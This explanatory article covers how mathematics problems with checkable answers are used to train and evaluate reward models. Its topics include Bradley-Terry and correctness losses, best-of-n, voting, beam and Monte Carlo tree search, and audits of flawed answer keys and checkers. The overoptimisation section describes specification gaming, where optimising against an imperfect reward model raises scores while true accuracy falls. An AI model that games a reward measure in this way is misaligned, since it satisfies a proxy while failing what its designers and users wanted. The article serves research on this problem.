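# Mathematics as a test domain for reward models: correctness labels, best-of-n sampling and tree search

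## Why mathematics is used to test reward models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. The same model can therefore give ten different answers when asked the same question ten times. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values give less likely tokens a greater chance. A model that gets a problem wrong on its first attempt may well get it right on its fourth, but the difficulty is then recognising that the fourth is correct.

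A reward model is a learned model that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score r(x, y). A higher score should mean a better response. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses: selecting training data, supplying the reward when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, and ranking outputs after the language model is deployed. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. Papers on mathematics often call the reward model a "verifier", although a learned score can't guarantee that a response is correct.

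### Scores from comparisons

For most reward models, a "better" response is one that a person preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

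The usual way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden strength and makes the chance that a beats b depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

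loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

A reward model incurs a loss of 0.13 on a pair if it scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3.1 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the loss doesn't make it comparable with a score on another prompt.

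Where every response is simply right or wrong, a developer can skip the pairs and predict correctness directly. Let p be the reward model's estimate of the probability that a solution is correct, and let c be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The cross-entropy loss for that one solution is

loss = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

The score now has a meaning on its own. A p of 0.9 means a predicted 90% chance that the solution is right, and anyone can check whether about nine in ten solutions with that score are right. The choice of loss may not matter much. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used squared error by default and saw a negligible difference when they switched to cross-entropy.

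### Eight pairs from six solutions

Cobbe and colleagues include roughly this problem in their paper. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person get? Beth bakes 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

Suppose a policy writes six solutions, A to F. A and B both get 6. C is correct until the last division and gets 5. D overlooks that each batch is two dozen and gets 3. E never converts dozens into cookies and gets 0.5. F multiplies by 16 instead of dividing and gets 1,536. An answer checker, a program that compares each final answer with the known one, marks A and B right and the other four wrong.

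Each of the two right solutions (A and B) is preferred to each of the four wrong ones (C, D, E and F), which gives 2 × 4 = 8 correctness preferences. The other seven of the 15 possible pairs, A with B and the six pairs among the wrong solutions, are unranked. In general, k right solutions out of n give k(n − k) preferences, so there are none when the policy gets everything right or everything wrong. Cross-entropy training can still use all six labels in those cases.

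Correctness is thus a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. If A and B are both correct but B takes three clear lines and A takes a page of detours, a teacher would prefer B, but correctness does not rank either above the other. It also does not rank C, which is one slip away from the answer, above F. Cross-entropy loss pulls the scores of A and B towards the same value, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss has no term comparing them, so any gap between their scores is a by-product of what the reward model learned from other pairs. These missing rankings are harmless for an experimenter who counts only right answers, but they would matter to someone who wanted readable solutions.

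The Bradley-Terry model allows for noisy judgments. If three judges in four prefer answer a to answer b, the loss is lowest when a's score exceeds b's by log 3, about 1.1. When labels are based on correctness, a right answer is always preferred to a wrong one, so a larger gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap is best. The gap can therefore keep growing throughout training, which makes its size poor evidence of how much confidence the preference deserves.

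### How often people agree

Human preference labels capture clarity, tone and other qualities that correctness leaves out, but labellers often disagree. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training comparisons agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In both groups, two labellers disagreed on roughly one pair in four, whereas random choices would differ on half.

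Other projects report similar figures. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers themselves picked the same best response out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement in *TaP* (2025) approached 80% on a sample of 300 prompts. But agreement depends heavily on what people are judging. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on 56.0% of pairs, barely better than chance.

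These numbers can be compared with the disagreement rate for GSM8K, the dataset that contains the problem about Beth's cookies. After writing the problems, contractors re-solved all of them, with nobody re-solving their own, and Cobbe and colleagues repaired or discarded every problem on which the answers differed. In a second check on a smaller subset, people still disagreed about 1.7% of problems. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this figure was measured after a round of cleaning and concerns answers rather than rankings. The labels may also be less reliable than it suggests, since a review cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the share of invalid GSM8K questions at 42%. Still, agreement on the answer is what matters here, because one agreed answer settles the label of every solution that any policy writes to that problem.

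### What a known answer buys

First, using mathematics saves labour. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and no person had to read any of the resulting 750,000 or so labelled solutions. But Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, saw no simple way to automate labels for the separate steps of a solution and had people label 800,000 steps.

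An answer checker can also label any number of solutions, from any policy. This matters because a reward model trained on one policy's mistakes may judge another's poorly. With human preferences, researchers have to collect new comparisons whenever the policy changes, as the InstructGPT team did. An answer checker can label the new policy's solutions just as it labeled the old one's. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, far more than they could have paid people to judge.

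The most important reason is probably that an experimenter can grade the reward model's choices against the truth. With human preferences, evaluation can be circular. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes it as perilous to evaluate a model with the same workforce whose labels trained it. Success shows that the model fits those judges, but not whether their judgments capture what anyone cares about. In mathematics, the experimenter lets the reward model pick one solution per problem and counts how many picks are right. The baseline for comparison is a random pick, which is right one time in three for Beth's six solutions. The upper limit is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, because no reward model can pick a correct solution that isn't among the samples.

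*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) combines 16,038 human preference pairs with 81,760 responses labelled for correctness, 32 for each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. A prompt with 16 right and 16 wrong responses gives 256 correctness preferences, one for each pairing of a right response with a wrong one.

Many tasks, such as arithmetic drills, have checkable answers, but mathematics also requires long chains of reasoning. One mistake can ruin everything after it, as Cobbe and colleagues stress, so even a capable policy produces a mixture of good and bad solutions. Mathematics problems also come at every level of difficulty. Epoch AI's *AI in math* makes the case for the subject on the grounds that software can verify the answers and the hardest problems reach the frontier of human knowledge. However, a right answer can come from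 wrong reasoning. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, name the gap between final-answer accuracy and verification of the reasoning as one of the field's open problems.

### Reward models and the ways to use them

An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reserves the term for models that predict correctness directly and calls a model trained on pairs of right and wrong answers an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, while other authors use the term for both. The wider use is more convenient because both kinds of model learn from the same information.

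A process reward model scores each step. Solution C goes wrong only in its third step, the final division. An outcome label marks the whole solution as incorrect, while step labels would mark the first two steps as correct and only the third as incorrect.

The simplest way to use either kind of reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. With a process reward model, this requires a rule for combining the step scores into one.

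Majority voting returns the most common final answer among the samples. It needs no reward model, so it is the baseline a reward model has to beat to be worth using. In Beth's case, voting succeeds with only two correct solutions out of six because the four mistakes lead to four different numbers. If three of the samples had made D's mistake, voting would have returned 3, but a good reward model could still have picked A or B.

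Tree search uses a reward model's scores before a solution is complete. The policy proposes several first steps, the reward model scores these partial solutions, and the search extends the promising ones and drops the rest. This repeats until a branch reaches an answer.

### The problem sets

According to *SPOT* (2026), GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems at the level of grade-school arithmetic. People wrote the problems for the dataset. Each takes two to eight steps to solve and requires nothing beyond early algebra, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.

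MATH is much harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each solution gives its final answer in a marked box. Their answer checker standardizes the format before comparing this answer with the reference, so 0.5 matches 1/2 and the factors of a product can appear in any order. They also gave 20 problems to a few university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8 in an hour, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

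Many papers test on only 500 of the MATH problems, a subset called MATH-500. Lightman and colleagues created it in the course of their work on reward models. They wanted more problems for their step labels, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training data and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. As *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) describes, the Mathematical Association of America holds two 15-problem exams a year, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. This makes answers trivial to check and lucky guesses rare. But 30 problems a year is a small sample. Each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a score of 60% has a standard error of about 9 points, so a small difference between two reward models on a single year's AIME is weak evidence that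 one is better.

Models have improved on these sets faster than forecast. In 2021 the best accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues measured on MATH was 6.9%, and they extrapolated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. *SAT* (2026) reports 95.0% on MATH-500 and 95.1% on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Scores on AIME rose somewhat later, and the same model scores 60% on the 2024 problems and 50% on those of 2025. Vals AI, on its *AIME* page (2026), gives 98.13% for the leading model as of April 16, 2026, and has stopped running the test on new releases.

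Saturated problem sets are of little use for work on reward models. If a policy is right 98% of the time, selecting among its samples can raise accuracy by at most two points, and the samples yield few preference pairs, since k correct answers among n samples give only k(n − k) pairs. Very hard problems are also of little use, because nearly every sample is wrong and a reward model has few correct answers to find. When *Riemann-Bench* (2026) appeared in April 2026, models with near-perfect AIME results scored below 10% on its 25 research-level problems. The older sets therefore remain useful mainly with small or old policies, and results on them show how well a reward model separates those policies' mistakes from their correct answers.

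## Theory: what best-of-n and tree search gain from an imperfect scorer

Suppose a policy solves a certain problem with probability p each time it writes a solution. The samples are independent, so all n of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.2, coverage is 67% for five samples and 89% for ten. Best-of-n can only return one of its samples, so its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, even with a perfect reward model.

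The formula applies to one problem at a time. Using it with the average p of a whole problem set overestimates coverage. If p is 0.4 on half the problems and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.2, but coverage can never exceed 50%.

The formula also assumes separate attempts. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, ask whether it also predicts what happens when one attempt runs for longer. It does so only if every extra block of computation is a fresh chance, but an unfinished proof may already contain the right idea and need only more time. They prove that when good ideas are rare and take more than one block to work out, a single long attempt beats several short ones that use the same total computation.

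### A scorer that accepts or rejects

An imperfect scorer might accept 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, with best-of-n returning a random accepted solution, or any solution if the scorer accepts none. With p = 0.2, a hundred samples contain on average 20 correct solutions, of which the scorer accepts 18, and 80 wrong ones, of which it accepts 8. So 18 of the 26 accepted solutions, or 69%, are correct. As n grows, accuracy approaches 69%, while coverage approaches 100%.

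On a harder problem with p = 0.01, a thousand samples contain 10 correct solutions and 990 wrong ones. The scorer accepts 9 of the correct solutions and 99 of the wrong ones, so only 8.3% of accepted solutions are correct. At n = 100, coverage is 63% but accuracy is still near 8%, and increasing n to 10,000 would leave it there.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 0.9/0.1 = 9. This raises odds of 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, but odds of 1 to 99 only to 1 to 11. Even if the scorer accepted every correct solution, accuracy on the harder problem would rise only to 9%. To reach 63%, the scorer would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of wrong solutions.

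Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that an imperfect scorer puts a ceiling on the accuracy resampling can reach, whatever the budget. They assume only that wrong solutions sometimes pass and that the software resamples until something does. Accuracy then can't exceed the probability that a passing solution is correct. If a stronger policy's single-attempt accuracy is above a weaker policy's ceiling, the weaker policy can never match it by resampling. Their evidence comes from programming, where they used a benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the scorer and a larger hidden set of tests to judge correctness. Among solutions that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. A proof checker removes the ceiling because it accepts no wrong proofs. If it fails to accept a correct proof, the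 search just needs more samples.

They also scored answers, giving 1 point for an accepted correct program and a penalty of up to 8 points for an accepted wrong one. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was finite and often below ten. A mixed problem set shows why. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.01, with the scorer above and a penalty of 1 point. An attempt at an easier problem earns 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 points on average, and an attempt at a harder one loses 0.09, so the first attempt gains slightly on average across the set. But the scorer accepts 26% of first attempts on the easier problems and only 11% on the harder ones. The problems left for a second attempt are therefore mostly the harder ones, and the second attempt loses points on average.

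### The limit of majority voting

Majority voting uses no scorer and has a different limit. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the policy's probability of giving that answer, so the policy's most common answer eventually wins (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024, *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*). If the right answer has probability 0.2, voting ends up right when no wrong answer has more than 0.15, but wrong when one has 0.3, even though coverage is nearly 100%. Over a whole problem set, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common.

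A compromise is weighted voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for each answer instead of counting every solution equally. With the accept-or-reject scorer, only accepted solutions count. On the problem with p = 0.01, accepted solutions with the right answer make up 0.9% of all samples, and accepted solutions with a particular wrong answer of probability q make up a fraction 0.1q. With enough samples, the right answer therefore wins if every wrong answer has a probability below 0.09. Best-of-n with the same scorer was right 8% of the time on this problem.

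That gain depends on the scorer's mistakes being unrelated to the answer. If the policy is prone to an error that the scorer also misses, weighting helps little.

### How far best-of-n moves from the policy

Best-of-n in effect creates a new policy that gives high-scoring responses more often than the original. The usual measure of how far the new policy is from the original is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the new policy than under the original.

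Rank all possible responses by score and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The highest of n such percentiles has density n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n makes the very top responses n times likelier and nearly eliminates the low ones. Averaging the logarithm of n·u^(n−1) gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

By the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the base policy is 0.19 nats at n = 2, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, so the policy moves away from the base policy slowly as n grows.

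Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, assuming a finite number of possible responses with no two scores the same. Several earlier papers had stated it as exact. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the better output's probability, by returning it every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include the same one twice.

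Full mathematics solutions are usually improbable enough, but tied scores also lower the divergence. With the accept-or-reject scorer and p = 0.2, the divergence levels off at log(1/0.26) ≈ 1.35, because once at least one sample is almost sure to pass, drawing more has almost no effect.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n scores higher than a single fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. If all n + 1 samples come from the same policy, the fresh one has the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1). At n = 4 the limit is 80%. A higher score doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

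### When more samples make things worse

As n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n can level off but can't fall if the scorer gives only two scores. With finer scores, it can fall. Suppose a reward model ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, except that one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that scores higher than anything else. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.2, best-of-n is right when the samples include a correct solution and none of these high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability 0.999^n − 0.799^n. Accuracy is 88% at n = 10 and peaks at 97% near n = 25. It then falls to 90% at n = 100 and 37% at n = 1,000 even though the average score of the returned solution keeps rising, an effect called overoptimisation.

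*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats it as a special case of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies a measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the experiment, a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, and its score counted as the truth. As optimisation moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve fitted for reinforcement learning:

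true reward = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β relative to α lets the policy move further before performance falls. The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall. In the later paper's experiments, which had no separate reward model and used GPT-4's judgments as the truth, a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Mathematics offers a better test because an answer checker can replace the gold model.

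Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive the rise and fall for best-of-n specifically. They assume that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the policy's own samples, is ε². They compare best-of-n with some better policy, and the result depends on a coefficient C, the average factor by which the better policy raises the probability of its responses. (They call C "coverage" too, but it is a different quantity from the one above.) If the better policy is the original one restricted to correct solutions, C is simply 1/p. With rewards between 0 and 1, and once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

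C·log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good response. The second term grows because they are also more likely to include one of the rare responses on which the reward model may be badly wrong. A small average error doesn't prevent this, because best-of-n selects for the worst errors. The reward model with the peculiar solutions has an ε² of only about 0.001, since nearly all its scores are right, yet √(n·ε²) reaches 1 at n = 1,000.

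Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n performs badly. Even with the best choice of n, its shortfall in these cases scales as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method's shortfall scales as ε. Mathematics graded as right or wrong is a more favourable case. Restricting the policy to correct solutions raises the probability of each one by the same factor, 1/p, which satisfies a stricter condition under which best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. By the theorem, the best n is then roughly (1/p)·log(1/ε). For p = 0.2 and ε² = 0.001 this is 17, up to an unspecified constant, and the true best n in the example is near 25. In practice, nobody knows ε or p for a new problem, so the best n is also unknown.

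Their remedy limits how much a high score can count. The algorithm computes a threshold from the scores of a first batch of samples. It then goes through a second batch, and the further a solution's score is above the threshold, the more likely the algorithm is to accept it. A setting β limits the increase in any response's probability to a factor of about 1/β. In the example with β = 0.1, the peculiar solutions make up about 0.5% of the returned solutions, however many samples the algorithm draws. The user has to choose β, however, and its ideal value again depends on C and ε.

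### Correct steps and promising steps

Tree search has to judge unfinished solutions, and there "correct" can mean two things. Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the policy proposes three first steps:

- A: "Pair the first number with the last: 1 + 100 = 101, 2 + 99 = 101, and so on."
- B: "Add from the left: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10."
- C: "Pair the first number with the last, which gives 99 pairs."

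Partial solutions A and B are correct and C contains a mistake, but B leaves 96 additions to do. If the policy gets each one wrong with probability 1% and never notices its errors, it finishes correctly from B with probability 0.99^96, or 38%. It might finish correctly from A 90% of the time. From C it might do so perhaps 10% of the time, because it sometimes notices the mistake. These probabilities are the values of the three partial solutions. They depend on the policy, so B has the same value as A for a policy that never makes arithmetic errors.

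A perfect judge of step correctness would give A and B the same score. With unlimited samples this would do no harm, since the search could catch each slip and sample that addition again. With limited samples, the search should use them on A, and only value ranks A above B. In the formal model of Feng and colleagues, a step-correctness label records only whether a correct ending is still possible, regardless of how likely the policy is to reach one. By that formula, even C would count as correct. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) uses "value" for something similar, whether any continuation leads to a correct solution, and A and B tie on that measure too.

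### Turning step scores into one score

The same distinction decides how to combine step scores when a process reward model ranks complete solutions. Take two three-step solutions, G and H:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| H | 0.50, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

If each score is the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and G is the better choice. The minimum, which is the score of the weakest step, is also higher for G. If the scores are values, H is better. Its value was low after the first step but rose with the later ones, and the last value already takes everything before it into account.

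Multiplying values also penalises length. Three steps at 0.9 have a product of 0.73 and six have 0.53, so splitting the same argument into smaller steps would lower its score. Feng and colleagues point out that ratios of successive values do multiply correctly. If the policy's chance was 0.2 before it wrote anything, H's ratios are 0.5/0.2, 0.6/0.5 and 0.95/0.6, and their product is 0.95/0.2. The 0.2 is the same for every solution, so this product ranks solutions exactly as the last-step rule does.

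Their experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500 agree with the theory. When the scorer was trained to estimate value, using the last step's score worked best and multiplying the step scores worked poorly. When it was trained on human step labels, using the minimum step score worked best overall and the product was close behind, perhaps because both rules combine several imperfect judgments of the same solution.

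### What a search can gain by checking each step

If a problem takes ten steps, and the policy gets each step right with probability 0.5 and never recovers from a wrong one, then on average one full solution in 1,024 is correct. Sampling complete solutions therefore takes about 10,000 steps per correct solution. A search with a perfect step scorer would resample each step until it was right, which takes two tries per step on average, or about 20 steps in total.

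An imperfect scorer changes the comparison. The table below gives the accuracy that each method approaches on a ten-step problem. Best-of-n draws many samples and applies the earlier accept-or-reject scorer to complete solutions. The step-by-step search resamples each step until a scorer accepts it. This step scorer either has the same error rates as the best-of-n scorer or is weaker, accepting 90% of correct steps and 50% of wrong ones.

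| Chance that a step is right | Best-of-n, scorer accepts 10% of wrong solutions | Search, scorer accepts 10% of wrong steps | Search, scorer accepts 50% of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 35% | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 94% | 75% |

On the hard problem, checking each step is far better if the scorer judges steps as reliably as it judges complete solutions, because the search gets ten chances to discard an error before it spoils the whole solution. On the easy problem, checking each step can gain almost nothing, and a weak step scorer does real damage because tree search relies on it ten times, while best-of-n uses a scorer only once. The benefit of tree search therefore depends largely on how well a reward model judges unfinished solutions. The calculation favors tree search in one respect, because it assumes that the scorer's mistakes at different steps are independent.

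### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam. In each round, the policy proposes several next steps for every partial solution, the reward model scores each extended solution, and the search keeps the highest-scoring ones and deletes the rest. Cinquin and colleagues use a beam of four with six proposals each, so the reward model scores 24 candidates per round and the search deletes 20. With a beam of one, this is greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring next step.

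If the scorer ranks the only good partial solution fifth in one round, a beam search that keeps four deletes it and can't return to it when the others fail. A wider beam makes such losses rarer but takes more compute.

Feng and colleagues soften the rule by making survival random. Their method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a population of partial solutions and, after each step, draws a new population from the old one, with repeats allowed. They show that when the policy proposes the steps, weights proportional to the square root of value minimize random variation at each stage. For A, B and C above, with values of 0.90, 0.38 and 0.10, this gives shares of 50%, 33% and 17%, so the weaker branches survive more often than they would if weighted by value (65%, 28% and 7%).

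### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) never deletes a branch. It came from game-playing programs, where the search alternates between two opponents. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that the version for language models has a single player and repeats four phases until the budget runs out.

The first phase, selection, walks down the tree from the problem statement. At each node s it takes the step a with the highest value of

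Q(s, a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier visits through that step, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search took step a from there. The first term favours steps that have done well, the second favours steps the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between them.

Suppose the search has made four visits to the adding problem. Two went through A with an average score of 0.7, one through B with 0.6 and one through C with 0.2. With c = 0.5 and ln 4 = 1.386, the formula gives

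A: 0.7 + 0.5 × √(1.386/2) = 1.12
B: 0.6 + 0.5 × √(1.386/1) = 1.19
C: 0.2 + 0.5 × √(1.386/1) = 0.79

The search selects B, which has a lower average than A but only one visit. In the second phase, expansion, the policy proposes next steps after B, and the search adds them to the tree as new nodes. In the third phase, the rollout, the policy writes a complete solution from one of the new nodes, and the reward model scores it, say at 0.9. In the last phase, backpropagation, the search updates the visit counts and averages along the path back to the root. B now has two visits and an average of 0.75, and the root has five visits.

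The search next selects B again, at 1.20 against 1.15 for A. If the rollout had scored 0.2, B's average would have dropped to 0.4 and the search would have selected A. B's true value is only 0.38, so if the scores of finished solutions are informative, more visits should lower its average and shift the search towards A. The drawback is that every iteration needs a rollout to the end of a solution.

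When a search returns only its highest-scoring completion, the average score of a partial solution's completions may be the wrong measure of its worth. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, instead use the expected highest score among N completions. Suppose every completion of one partial solution scores 0.5, while completions of another score 1 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, but with ten completions the second has an expected best score of 0.89, against 0.5 for the first. If all scores are either 0 or 1, the two measures rank partial solutions in the same order, because the expected maximum then rises with the average.

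Li and colleagues use this quantity in a two-stage search, which samples a few completions from each of several partial solutions, predicts how high each could score, and uses the rest of the sampling budget on the most promising. Assuming that the highest scores follow the tail of a normal distribution, they prove that best-of-n would need a polynomially larger budget to reach the same expected score. But these scores come from the reward model, so if it has errors of the kind described earlier, a search that needs fewer samples to reach high scores will also need fewer to find those errors.

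### Which search suits which scorer

Cinquin and colleagues distinguish three scenarios. In the most favourable one, the reward model ranks possible next steps correctly at every point, so greedy search is enough and a wide beam or rollouts would waste computation. The search still can't list every possible next step, so it has to decide when to stop sampling. They treat this as a stopping problem in which another sample is worth taking if the expected improvement over the best score so far exceeds a penalty for taking it. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty were 0.01 per sample, the search should stop once it found a step scoring above about 0.86.

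In the second scenario, the scores of unfinished solutions are useless, but those of finished ones still track correctness. A search should ignore the intermediate scores and return the finished solution with the highest score, as best-of-n does when it uses only the last step's score. MCTS in the form described above also remains usable, because it averages only the scores of finished solutions. Greedy and beam search would choose steps based on noise.

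In the case between these, intermediate scores are informative but unreliable, so the reward model undervalues some good partial solutions and overvalues some bad ones. Cinquin and colleagues say it is unclear what objective a search should use here. A beam that keeps several partial solutions offers some protection, because a good one can survive a mediocre score, whereas greedy search keeps only the highest-scoring one. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, is also vulnerable, because a single inflated score can redirect it. Cinquin and colleagues place the process reward model they tested between the second scenario and this one, and in their measurements no form of tree search beat best-of-n.

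## Audits of the correctness label

Every correctness preference depends on comparing a solution's final answer with a known one, and this comparison can mislead in three ways. The known answer may be wrong. The answer checker may reject an equivalent answer, such as "180 minutes" when the known answer is "3 hours". A solution may also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, in which case the label is accurate for the answer but not for the solution as a whole.

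### Wrong answer keys

Suppose the person who wrote the key to the problem about Beth's cookies made the same mistake in the last division as solution C and recorded 5 instead of 6. The answer checker would mark C right and the other five solutions wrong, which would give five preferences. Two would rank C above A and B, which are correct, and three would rank it above D, E and F, which are wrong, as C is. If the key had 7 instead, no solution would match it and there would be no preferences. A wrong key therefore does the most harm to preference pairs when the policy tends to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

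Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of GSM8K problems are faulty, based on the 1.7% on which their contractors still disagreed. That error rate hardly matters for a policy that fails half the problems, but Qwen3-4B fails only 4.9%, so faulty problems could account for about a third of its apparent mistakes. The estimate may also be too low, since two people who misread a question in the same way would agree, and the later review described above found far more invalid questions.

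FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, had a larger correction. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and experts reviewed every problem for errors and ambiguity. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI said on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, out of what must have been 350. In the hardest tier, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty, a rate no higher than in the other tiers.

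A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, so reviewers probably couldn't solve each one again the way the GSM8K contractors did. The 42% covers errors of every kind, so the share of problems with a wrong answer in the key may be well below that. Backlist's news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores but left rankings broadly similar, as one would expect if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score at about the same rate.

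Some problems have no right answer because they contain contradictions or lack necessary assumptions. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, a benchmark by 64 mathematicians that includes 99 such problems. A model gets credit only for pointing out the flaw. The best model did so on just under half of them, and models in the Qwen3 family on less than 3%. Developers therefore can't rely on a policy to flag a broken problem. It will usually give an answer, and if that answer matches the key, the checker will mark it right.

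### Checkers that follow rules

A rule-based checker applies hand-written rules to decide whether a final answer equals the known one. The simplest rules compare strings of characters. More elaborate checkers parse the formula, so they can match equivalent expressions such as 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2. But no set of rules covers every way of writing an answer. A checker may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or an interval with the equivalent pair of inequalities. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Math-Verify, a widely used checker, can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers, and that parsing the known answer can alter it and make the key incorrect.

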